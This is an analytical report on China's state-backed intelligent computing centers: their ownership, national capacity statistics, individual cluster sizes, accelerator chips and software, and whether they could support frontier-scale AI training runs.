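# China's State-Backed Intelligent Computing Centers: Chips, Interconnect, Utilization and Relevance to Frontier AI

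## What are intelligent computing centers, and what does frontier training require?

An intelligent computing center (*zhisuan zhongxin*) is a data center equipped mainly with accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. Since 2020, China's central government, its provinces and cities, and three state telecom companies have commissioned many of these centers, some in eight national hub regions and others in individual cities. Businesses, universities and AI developers use them to train new models and to adapt or run existing ones. The centers' combined size alone does not determine whether they can help produce the most capable AI models, because a large training run needs thousands of accelerators working together on one job.

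Ordinary data centers use general-purpose processors to run websites, databases and storage. Supercomputing centers mostly run scientific simulations, which usually use 64 bits per number because small rounding errors can build up. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, and accelerators get most of their speed from this. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies, divides national capacity into general-purpose computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) lists 633 large data centers, 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 intelligent computing centers for 2023.

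The Chinese definition also includes public service. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, describes AI computing infrastructure in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) as a public facility that supplies data and algorithm services along with computing power. The operators of many city centers accordingly aim to run them as a kind of local utility for AI, which is a different goal from building a frontier model.

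### The hub program

The eight hubs belong to a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing (*dongshu xisuan*). Hanso traces the idea to a March 2020 document from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency. A pilot in the western city of Lanzhou followed that September, and four central agencies issued guidelines at the end of the year. An implementation plan came in May 2021, and construction officially began on 17 February 2022. That month, China's State Council announced the approval of eight hubs and ten data-center clusters and compared the program with the country's large water, gas and electricity transfers.

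Most data centers stood in the east, where land and power were short, while the west had space and plenty of wind and sun. So the planners split the work by urgency. Eastern hubs were to take "hot" data, which users need quickly and often, and western hubs were to take "cold" data, such as backups and offline analysis. *Eastern Data, Western Computing* (Huld) lists AI alongside finance and video calls among the time-sensitive tasks for the east. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) describes the same division.

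Nobody designed these hubs with giant training runs in mind. The 2021 targets that Hanso lists were a 60 percent utilization rate for racks, network delay under 20 milliseconds, and a ratio of total electricity to computing electricity below 1.3. None of these targets concerns how many accelerators can work on one job. The emphasis on AI came later, when the October 2023 action plan called for concentrating new intelligent computing centers in the western hubs and in areas with an established AI industry. By early 2025, intelligent computing made up 80.8 percent of the hubs' capacity, according to CAICT. Training suits the west well because a few milliseconds of delay between the data center and Shanghai do not matter in a run that lasts months.

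The program has since grown into a national computing network, meant to connect centers and allocate work among them through shared platforms. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes an "8+10+3" layout of eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones for coordinating computing and electricity. It puts China's total intelligent computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS (a unit explained below) in June 2026.

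### Who owns the capacity

A center counts as state-backed if a government body, state investment company or state telecom operator funds, owns or commissions it. A hub center is any center in a hub region. A local center serves the city, county or province that commissioned it, and may also be in a hub region.

The National Data Administration, which opened in 2023, coordinates the program nationally. Each hub also has its own leading group, in several cases under a provincial official. By June 2024, direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan, a figure Hanso takes from the administration's director. That investment had prompted more than 200 billion yuan in total spending. Central budget funds and very long-term treasury bonds pay for part of the national data infrastructure. The largest investors include the telecom operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom,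 as well as private companies such as Huawei and ByteDance.

The table draws on Hanso's compilation of investors. It names examples and is far from complete.

| Hub | Clusters | State telecom investors | Private investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | China Telecom, China Unicom | Alibaba, 21Vianet |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | Huawei, ByteDance |
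| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | China Telecom, China Unicom | Baidu, ByteDance |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | China Mobile, China Telecom | CloudWalk |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | Huawei |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | China Mobile, China Telecom | Huawei, Tencent, NetEase |
| Gansu | Qingyang | China Mobile | none listed |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | none listed | Tencent, Baidu, Amazon Web Services |

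Treating a hub's headline capacity as the government's own therefore overstates what the state has, possibly by a lot. In Inner Mongolia, for example, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence by mid-2026, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily.

CAICT summarizes each telecom operator's tiered plan. China Mobile runs two very large centers, in Hohhot and Harbin, and has opened a first batch of 13 regional ones. China Telecom has public centers in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou and is building large ones near the big eastern and southwestern cities. China Unicom plans one very large center, a middle layer of centers that train and run models, and many small local sites that only run them.

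City governments or state investment companies usually start local centers. An early one opened in Wuhan in May 2021, and even Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei, has one. Technology companies supply the equipment and sometimes help run the centers. The Chongqing AI innovation center uses Huawei's Ascend hardware, ZTE equipped a pool of about a thousand accelerators for China Mobile's Shandong branch, and Baidu provides safety and compliance services to local centers. Huawei both invests in the hubs and supplies centers owned by others, so its involvement in a project does not show who owns it.

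### How to count computing

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOPs measure the total computation in a training run, while FLOPS, with a capital S, measures a machine's speed in FLOPs per second. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second and one EFLOPS is 10^18. Chinese sources often shorten these units to P and E.

These are peak rates, and they depend on the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP32 in 32, and the same accelerator can do far more FP16 than FP32 operations per second. Most Chinese figures for intelligent computing use FP16. But according to Hanso, the government's 2025 goal of 300 EFLOPS for all computing was in FP32, so comparing it directly with an FP16 total can't show that China beat its target several times over.

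No cluster reaches its peak computing rate in practice, because accelerators wait for data, memory and each other. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of that peak rate that goes into useful model training. After surveying the industry, CAICT considers an MFU of 40 to 50 percent fairly good.

A center with a peak of 1 EFLOPS and an MFU of 40 percent does 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^22 in a full day of training.

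### Pretraining, fine-tuning and inference

Pretraining produces the basic model. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts its parameters a little after each batch. CAICT attributes 90 to 99 percent of training computation to this stage. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 100 days, and Meta's Llama 3 used about 16,000 of the newer H100 chips for 54 days.

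Frontier training requires fast calculation and more memory than any single accelerator has. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes in FP16, and training needs several times that for intermediate values. Engineers therefore split the model and the data across thousands of accelerators. Because these must exchange results at every step, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole group, and the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips.

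CAICT also uses a second measure, the linear speedup ratio, which is a cluster's speed as a percentage of its servers' combined speed when each runs alone. Good networks bring it above 90 percent, and the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads reaches 91 percent on models of 70 to 130 billion parameters. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a high MFU, because a cluster can scale almost perfectly even if each server makes poor use of its own chips.

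Pretraining also requires a cluster to keep running for months. If each accelerator fails once in ten years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will have a failure about every nine hours. Because the accelerators depend on one another, one failure can stop the job, and the operators must then restart it from the last saved copy. The cluster therefore needs spare parts, frequent saving and staff who can find the faulty card quickly.

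After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens what worked. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. This stage can add a good deal to a model's capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining result but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So CAICT's figure of 90 to 99 percent may be too high for the newest models.

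Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, such as a hospital's records or a bank's documents. CAICT finds that about 90 percent of training demand is for fine-tuning models of around ten billion parameters or fewer, and that a center of about 100 PFLOPS can handle it. Links between machines and long uninterrupted runs matter much less for fine-tuning because the job is short and fits on few machines.

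Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. For each token, the accelerator has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, so memory size and data-transfer speed usually limit inference more than computing speed does. Delay also matters, and CAICT allows about 50 milliseconds for online chat and 200 for generating images. But users' requests are independent, so an operator can spread them over many separate machines. If a server breaks, this reduces capacity but the other servers keep running.

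The rental market reflects the difference. Centers usually price pretraining by the server-month and fine-tuning or inference by the card-hour.

### The yardstick of 10^26 operations

CAICT calls for a cluster with EFLOPS-scale capacity and around ten thousand accelerators to pretrain models of 100 billion parameters or more. This is a sensible minimum for training a large model, but a poor test of whether a cluster can train a frontier model, because it doesn't specify the total training compute.

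A better test is a frontier training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law SB 53. The 1 EFLOPS center from the example above would take almost eight years to complete it, and a 100 PFLOPS local center would take nearly eighty. Finishing in 100 days at the same MFU would require a peak of about 29 EFLOPS, or about 29,000 H100-class accelerators working on one job. CAICT's figures for GPT-4 imply that its training took roughly a quarter of 10^26 operations, assuming an MFU of 40 percent.

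The 10^26-operation threshold is less of a barrier to frontier training than it seemed even recently. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of them advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's computing and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now wants regulators to lower the threshold to 10^25.

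Not every center capable of 10^25 operations can produce a frontier model. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a developer without the same methods will get less from the same computing. The figure for a single run also excludes the experiments that came before it. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models may well exceed 10^26, and guessed that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27. So 10^26 is a fair middle value for late 2026, since many strong models used less and the largest probably used more.

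Whether a particular center can do such a run comes down to a short formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of accelerators × peak rate of each × MFU × share of time running)

The number of accelerators in the formula is the number in one cluster, not a province's total across twenty sites. The peak rate depends on the chips, and the MFU depends largely on the links between them and on the software. Availability covers the last term, but also whether one customer can use the whole cluster for months at a stretch, which the formula leaves out. The idle centers that reporters found in 2024 and 2025 are relevant to frontier training only where the unused accelerators are in one place and on one fast network.

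## How large are the individual centers?

China Mobile's cluster in Harbin, one of the largest state-backed ones, has a peak of 6.93 EFLOPS, and many city centers have less than a tenth of that. China's official total for intelligent computing was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 and 2,185 EFLOPS a year later, but the accelerators are spread across a great many sites with different owners. Nobody can therefore use the full 2,185 EFLOPS together, which at an MFU of 40 percent would perform 10^26 operations in about 32 hours.

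### What the national totals count

Both totals are peak FP16 rates. CAICT states the format for the 788 EFLOPS, and IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) states it for the 2,185 EFLOPS, which MIIT announced in July 2026. The totals measure capacity, so idle accelerators add as much to them as busy ones.

The totals almost certainly include private clouds. An Nvidia A100 peaks at about 0.3 PFLOPS in FP16, so 788 EFLOPS equals roughly 2.5 million A100s. CAICT, citing the market research firm IDC, puts China's entire 2024 accelerator market at just over 2.7 million units. State bodies would have needed nearly a full year of the country's purchases to reach 788 EFLOPS by themselves. CAICT also attributes 53 percent of intelligent computing use to internet companies and only 9 percent to government.

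An older method covered private machines. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* added up six years of server shipments, multiplied them by the average server's performance and converted the result to FP32. It estimated China's total computing power in 2021 at 202 EFLOPS. CAICT's separate figure for data centers and intelligent computing centers was 140 EFLOPS.

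The government has since begun to monitor some centers directly. The Xinhua report *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) gives a total of 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July 2026, of which the national monitoring platform covered 1,450. The figure for the other 1,000 EFLOPS presumably comes from owners' reports or estimates.

Official totals for June 2026 also differ by about a tenth. The head of the National Institute of Data Development put the total at 2,400 EFLOPS, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), while MIIT put it at 2,185. Six months earlier, MIIT and the National Data Administration had both put it at 1,590.

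### How much of the growth is real?

| Date | Intelligent computing, EFLOPS | Number format |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | not stated |
| June 2025 | 788 | FP16 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 (MIIT) | FP16 |

The jump in early 2025 comes mostly from a change in how computing power was counted. Huanqiu's *算力全球第二,数字中国建设基座更稳固* (2025) gives 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2024, out of 280 for all kinds of computing. The 280 was very likely measured in FP32, since the government's 2025 goal was 300 EFLOPS in FP32. Six months later, the figure for intelligent computing was almost nine times as high. But an August 2025 industry forecast in People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) put growth for the whole year at only a little over 40 percent. A switch from FP32 to FP16 can easily explain a gap of this size.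 Joining the two series would show 24-fold growth in eighteen months, mostly because of the change in counting.

The growth after June 2025 looks much more genuine. MIIT's reported increase of 177 percent matches the rise from 788 to 2,185 EFLOPS, so the ministry compared two figures from one series. The racks added in the second half of 2025 could also have held the new equipment. CAICT counted 10.85 million standard racks in use in June 2025, and *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (赵, 2026) gives 13.73 million for the end of the year. Intelligent computing capacity grew by about 800 EFLOPS over those six months, which is less than one A100's worth for each added rack.

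Wider coverage may still explain part of the increase. Reported capacity doubled in six months, well above the 40 percent forecast, and growth then slowed to 37 percent in the first half of 2026 by MIIT's count. The government was setting up its monitoring in the same period, and some of the newly reported capacity may already have been running. The published figures don't separate this capacity from new construction.

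### The hub figure from early 2025

CAICT also reports a National Data Administration figure of 215.5 EFLOPS for the eight hubs in the first quarter of 2025. Intelligent computing made up 80.8 percent of that, or about 174 EFLOPS, which would be 22 percent of the national 788 EFLOPS in June 2025.

That share and the later ones can't both be right. Internet Info Agency reported in August 2026 that the hubs held nearly 90 percent of the country's intelligent computing. If the hubs had started with 174 EFLOPS in June 2025 and received every accelerator added after that, they would have held only 72 percent a year later. Construction in the spring of 2025 could explain the difference only if the national total had almost doubled between March and June.

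The hub figure doesn't fit the older series either, because 174 EFLOPS is nearly twice the total for the entire country three months earlier, which was 90 EFLOPS. The hub figure may mix number formats, or it may cover only the designated data-center clusters within each hub region. Dividing it by either national total would therefore not give a reliable share.

Statements about new capacity are more consistent with the later share. In August 2025 the head of the National Data Administration said that the hubs accounted for more than 60 percent of new capacity, according to China Daily (2025), and 赵 gives more than 80 percent for 2025 as a whole.

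Three of the eight hubs are in the east, however, around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of Guangdong, where private companies use much of the capacity. Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centers that serve Huawei, JD.com and other firms, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). IT之家 reports that eastern China had 55.9 percent of the national total in June 2026 and western China had 32.6 percent.

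### From Harbin to the city centers

The table gives examples from each size class. Most figures come from CAICT, and those for Beijing and Jinan come from Huanqiu. Each date is the date of the figures unless an opening date is given.

| Site | Owner or type | Date | Peak rate, PFLOPS | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing public AI computing platform | city platform | mid-2025 | over 10,000 | – |
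| Harbin | China Mobile | 2025 | 6,930 | ten-thousand-card class |
| Hohhot | China Mobile | 2025 | – | ten-thousand-card class |
| Lingang, Shanghai | China Telecom | 2025 | – | ten-thousand-card class |
| Lingang, Shanghai | China Unicom | 2025 | – | – |
| Jinan | local center | opened March 2025 | 1,000 | – |
| Wuhan | local center | opened May 2021 | 400 | – |
| Wuxi, average of 20 centers | city platform | 2025 | 178 | – |
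| Guizhou hub center | hub center | 2025 | 116 | – |
| Yunnan | state transport company | 2025 | 100 | – |
| Shandong | China Mobile | 2025 | – | 1,024 |

CAICT calls the Harbin center the largest single-cluster center of any telecom operator in the world. Matching its 6.93 EFLOPS would take about 22,000 accelerators as fast as an A100. China Telecom has trained a trillion-parameter model on its Lingang pool, which uses domestic accelerators. China Unicom has a separate center in the same district.

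Beijing's platform has a higher peak than Harbin, but a "platform" may combine capacity from many sites. In Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, the platform's 3,555 PFLOPS come from 20 centers, and 524 PFLOPS are outside the city. Shanghai's scheduling platform offers more than 18 EFLOPS from the state telecom operators and private companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime, with some of the capacity in Karamay, in the far northwest. A platform like this can help customers find accelerators, but its total doesn't show the size of any one cluster. Beijing's platform may or may not be more concentrated than these.

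City totals are even less precise. CAICT puts Shanghai at 100 EFLOPS in July 2025 and Beijing at more than 33 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Shenzhen's total, over 62 EFLOPS in March 2025, includes centers still under construction.

The centers below the telecom clusters are much smaller. Jinan's center was the first high-performance AI cluster in Shandong, a province of about 100 million people, to reach 1 EFLOPS. Harbin's center has 17 times the capacity of Wuhan's and about 60 times that of Guizhou's hub center. Changan, a state-owned carmaker, has 1.42 EFLOPS for its work on self-driving cars, more than three times the capacity of the Wuhan center, which serves the whole city.

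Local centers therefore make up a much larger share of the country's centers than of its computing capacity. If all 60 centers that Hanso lists for 2023 had been as large as Wuhan's, their combined capacity would have been 24 EFLOPS, about 3 percent of the national total in June 2025. Cities have opened more centers since, so the share may now be higher, but it would take thousands of centers the size of Wuhan's to reach 2,185 EFLOPS.

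Part of the remaining capacity is in large facilities. According to 赵, China had 42 ten-thousand-card clusters at the end of 2025. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (古 and 杨, 2026) reports 52 facilities with at least 10,000 accelerators in June 2026. A facility could contain several clusters, so the two counts may not match exactly. If all 52 facilities had Harbin's peak rate, they would have 360 EFLOPS, about a sixth of the national total. So either some of them are far larger than Harbin or most of the capacity is in smaller facilities, and probably both. The largest are likely to include private sites.

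Jiangsu, the province that includes Wuxi, gives some idea of the smaller sites. The provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 284 data centers and 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025. That averages about 230 PFLOPS per data center, close to the Wuxi average. The capacity must be unevenly distributed, since some of the 284 are ordinary data centers with few or no accelerators.

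### The largest clusters elsewhere

In 2025 the biggest state telecom clusters were similar in size to the private Chinese clusters that CAICT describes. Baidu had a ten-thousand-card cluster of its own Kunlun chips, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model on a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs. Alibaba says its Lingjun system can grow to 100,000 GPUs, but this is a design limit, and an installed cluster may be much smaller.

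China's first domestic 100,000-card cluster went into use by July 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). That month the Chinese server maker Sugon showed its Dawning 8000, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes as the country's first domestically produced 100,000-card supercluster. The two reports very likely describe the same system. Even with accelerators no faster than an A100, it would peak at about 31 EFLOPS, more than four times Harbin's peak and just above the 29 EFLOPS needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations.

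The Dawning 8000 could therefore be the most important exception to the points above about size. Sugon makes the system, but that does not establish who owns the running cluster or who can rent it. Having 100,000 accelerators also does not mean that all of them can work efficiently on one job.

American clusters passed Harbin's size some time ago. The 25,000 A100s behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a peak of about 7.8 EFLOPS. The 16,000 H100s Meta used for Llama 3 had a peak of about 16 EFLOPS. By 2025, the American company xAI was reporting around 200,000 Nvidia accelerators, mostly H100s and newer models, in its Colossus cluster in Memphis. That comes to roughly 200 EFLOPS, which is nearly 30 times Harbin's peak and six to seven times that of a 100,000-card Chinese cluster with A100-class chips. The second ratio would be smaller if the Chinese chips are faster than A100s.

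These are older American figures, and the largest clusters of late 2026 are probably bigger. Nesov, a forum commenter, guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will use 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Finishing that in 100 days would require about 430 EFLOPS at an MFU of 40 percent. His guess is weak evidence, and a developer could take longer or use several sites, but it suggests that even a 100,000-card cluster of A100-class chips would be small for such a run.

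### Why the sum of peak rates says so little

Wuxi's platform, for example, has 3.6 EFLOPS spread across 20 centers. Together they could in theory finish 10^26 operations in a little over two years, but an average center would need about 45 years by itself. A customer who rents all 20 does not get one large cluster, because the links between centers are much slower than those inside a building and the chips may differ from one center to the next.

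Training a model on all the capacity in a national total would face further obstacles. Much of that capacity belongs to companies that need it for their own models and customers. Some accelerators are several years old. Others process users' requests all day, and their owners would have to shut down a service to use them for training.

The national total can also grow without any change in the largest possible training run. Fifty new city centers of 200 PFLOPS each would add 10 EFLOPS, more than Harbin's peak, but none of them could train a larger model than Wuhan's center can now. Conversely, a new cluster of 31 EFLOPS would have more than four times Harbin's peak but add only 1.4 percent to the national total of June 2026, much less than the difference between MIIT's figure and the data institute's.

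Official targets also don't show how large individual centers will be. MIIT plans to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), and could do so with thousands of small centers or a few dozen enormous ones. The same article reports China Mobile's plans for gigawatt-level parks, which are more informative for frontier training because a single park of that size could hold far more accelerators than Harbin does.

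## Which chips do they use?

Most of the state-backed centers that name their chips use Chinese accelerators, and Huawei's Ascend series is probably the most common. Some centers also have Nvidia chips, some of which date from before the United States restricted exports, but nobody has published a full count. The choice matters for frontier training because a run needs more chips if each one is slower or if immature software lowers the MFU.

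### What the named centers have

China Mobile's pool in Shandong has 304 Tiangai 150 and 720 Tiangai 100 cards, according to CAICT. Both models come from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai chip startup. The older Tiangai 100 has an advertised peak of 147 TFLOPS, so the 720 cards have a combined advertised peak of about 106 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS). The pool runs inference, and ZTE software manages the two generations of cards together.

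Pan's *China sees glut of AI data centres* reports that the much larger Harbin cluster has 18,000 domestic GPUs but doesn't name their maker. Dividing the cluster's 6.93 EFLOPS by that number gives 385 TFLOPS per chip. The faster versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B reach about that rate, while its successor, the 910C, is roughly twice as fast. Harbin therefore probably consists largely of 910Bs, though a mix of chips from different makers could produce the same average. China Mobile has adapted its own large model to several Chinese chips, according to CAICT.

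| Center | Owner or type | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong pool | China Mobile | 1,024 Iluvatar | in use |
| Harbin | China Mobile | 18,000 domestic, maker not named | in use |
| Lingang, Shanghai | China Telecom | about 10,000 domestic, maker not named | in use |
| Shaoguan | China Telecom | Huawei Ascend | in use |
| Chongqing AI innovation center | local center | Huawei Ascend | in use |
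| Hangzhou AI computing center | local center | domestic, maker not named | in use |
| Jixi, Heilongjiang | local center | Enflame, with other Chinese suppliers | planned in 2024 |

Alibaba's chips are also used in a state telecom center. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) mentions a new data center that China had showcased as running only on domestic chips. This was almost certainly China Unicom's center in Xining, in the western province of Qinghai, where Alibaba's chip unit T-Head supplied most of the accelerators.

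There is less evidence about the other makers. CAICT names Hygon, along with Ascend, as a brand that centers should support. Sugon is Hygon's largest shareholder, so Hygon's accelerators would be a natural choice for Sugon's 100,000-card Dawning 8000. Moore Threads has equipped a center under its own Kuae brand. The best-documented large cluster of Kunlunxin chips belongs to Baidu, the private company that designs them. Cambricon's biggest customers also seem to be private companies.

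### Nvidia chips from before and after the export controls

Which Nvidia chips a center could have bought legally depends largely on when it opened. The United States began restricting Nvidia's best accelerators, the A100 and H100, in 2022. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which calculate as fast as the originals but have slower links to other chips. After the United States restricted those too in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's calculation speed. A center could therefore have legally bought A100s if it opened in 2021, or A800s if it opened in early 2023, but those chips are now several years old.

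Newer Nvidia chips also appear in procurement records, mostly in small numbers. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters article, describes purchases by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research in Xi'an. In October 2026, the university bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan. In January, its cybersecurity school had rented servers with eight H200s each for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, under two seven-month contracts. Another institute there rented at least 24 A100s for engineering simulations.

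These records prove that restricted chips are available to buy and rent from suppliers in China. The records don't show where the suppliers got the chips, or whether any of the rented servers were in a state-backed center. The quantities are also far too small to pretrain a large model.

Gaming cards are another way around the restrictions. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that the national supercomputing center in Jinan made a small purchase of RTX 5090 gaming cards and DGX Spark desktop AI computers in June 2026. Researchers can test and fine-tune models on such equipment, but the cards have little memory and no fast links to each other.

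### How the chips compare

The table gives approximate peak rates in FP16. The Nvidia, Iluvatar and Moore Threads figures come from the manufacturers. Huawei publishes little about the 910 series, so the figures for those chips are widely used estimates. The last column assumes 10^26 operations in 100 days at an MFU of 40 percent, as in the earlier example.

| Chip | Peak rate, TFLOPS | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Chips for 10^26 operations in 100 days |
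|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 93,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.4 | 29,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 29,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 196,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 180 | 8.0 | 13,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 288 | 8.0 | 13,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | up to 400 | 64 | 1.6 | 72,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 128 | 3.2 | 37,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 500 | 112 | 1.4 | 58,000 |
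| Cambricon 590 | 250 | – | – | 116,000 |
| Iluvatar Tiangai 100 | 147 | 32 | 1.2 | 197,000 |
| Moore Threads S4000 | 100 | 48 | 0.8 | 289,000 |

Huawei's 910C, which puts two processor dies in one package, comes fairly close to Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, but has only about a third of the B200's peak rate. Chinese practitioners at a big AI conference in Shanghai in 2026 put Huawei's accelerators roughly two generations behind the leading international chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The figures in the table are broadly consistent with that estimate.

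Even so, 37,000 chips is a possible number, since Huawei ships more than that in an ordinary month. But nobody is likely to build a single cluster of 200,000 or more Tiangai 100s or S4000s. The last column also favors the Chinese chips, since it assumes they would reach the same MFU as Nvidia's.

Memory capacity and bandwidth matter more for inference. The H20 calculates slowly, but it has more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100, so it is still a good chip for inference. Huawei also aimed the newer 950PR at inference. It suits the first stage, when the model reads the user's prompt and calculation speed matters more, which is why it has lower memory bandwidth than the 910C.

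Some published comparisons are wrong. The BestHub blog post *Why the NDRC’s ‘Table‑Slap’ Demands Domestic AI Models Use Home‑Made Chips* says the 950PR has 2.87 times the performance of an H100. But it also lists the 950PR's peak as 1 PFLOPS in FP8, an 8-bit number format in which an H100 reaches almost 2 PFLOPS. The ratio would make more sense as a comparison with the H20. The post's estimate that the Cambricon 590 has about 80 percent of an A100's performance is more believable, so the table uses it.

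### CUDA, CANN and the cost of moving a model

Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework, as a series of operations such as multiplying two matrices. Other software must then turn each operation into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's software for this is CUDA, a platform released in 2007 that includes a compiler and large libraries of finely tuned routines. Huawei's counterpart is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks).

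Huawei provides an adapter that lets PyTorch use CANN, so a standard model may need few changes. Unusual operations can take more work, since researchers tend to write new routines for CUDA first, and Huawei or the customer must then write an Ascend version. An operation may also run correctly on Ascend but slowly, because nobody has tuned it yet. Errors are harder to track down, since fewer programmers have seen them before.

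CAICT describes how ZTE and a power-grid company moved more than 140 models to a pool of about a thousand Chinese accelerators. After a migration tool analyzed each model, engineers wrote the missing operations and then tuned the finished system. The models' answers were as accurate as on Nvidia chips. CAICT reports that speed improved significantly but doesn't compare it with Nvidia's, which may mean that the pool was still slower.

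At the Shaoguan center, China Telecom's engineers got 2.5 to 4.3 times as much output from each Ascend chip by tuning how the chips ran DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. They merged some operations, separated the reading of prompts from the writing of answers, and changed how the chips shared the work. Tuning would have helped an Nvidia system as well, so only part of the gain made up for weaknesses in Ascend's software.

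The cost of moving a model to different chips is partly engineers' time and partly the extra chips that an untuned model uses. The sources don't give a typical price, and it probably varies enormously. A popular Chinese model may cost a customer almost nothing to move, because Huawei or the center has already done the work. The Chongqing center, for example, offers six versions of DeepSeek-R1 on its Ascend hardware, and a center in Nanjing has tuned and adapted more than 150 models. A laboratory with an unusual model design has to pay the full cost itself. A long training run is also riskier than inference, because a small numerical fault can ruin weeks of work. DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

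In 2024, a former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that domestic GPUs worked only with certain models, and that anyone who wanted to use foreign models needed Nvidia cards instead of government-owned computing. CAICT's examples from a year later suggest that domestic GPUs could by then run many more models, though nearly all the models it names are Chinese.

Chinese chipmakers also each have their own software, so a model that runs well on Ascend needs more work before it runs on Cambricon, and a city that bought from three suppliers may have to do the job three times. Several makers try to avoid this by imitating CUDA. A cluster of brain-inspired chips in Hangzhou has a CUDA-like layer that works with PyTorch, and CAICT says customers can run many open models on it without converting them. Moore Threads and Iluvatar also make it fairly easy to reuse CUDA programs, which may give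 them an advantage over Huawei with small customers, even though their chips are slower.

### From tacit orders to a ban

Government pressure to buy Chinese chips began informally. By 2024, many government-backed projects had tacit orders to prefer domestic processors and memory, according to Pan. In March of that year, Shanghai's government proposed that domestic chips make up more than half of the chips in the city's intelligent computing centers by 2025. A data-center adviser later said this quota had become mandatory national policy, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited by PC Gamer. The national quota is much less certain than the Shanghai guideline because the claim comes from one anonymous source.

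Local governments built more intelligent computing centers in 2025, many with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese", according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). That summer, the authorities also reviewed the security of Nvidia's processors and urged AI companies to buy domestic GPUs during the review. Most of these companies were private, so the campaign had already spread beyond state-backed centers.

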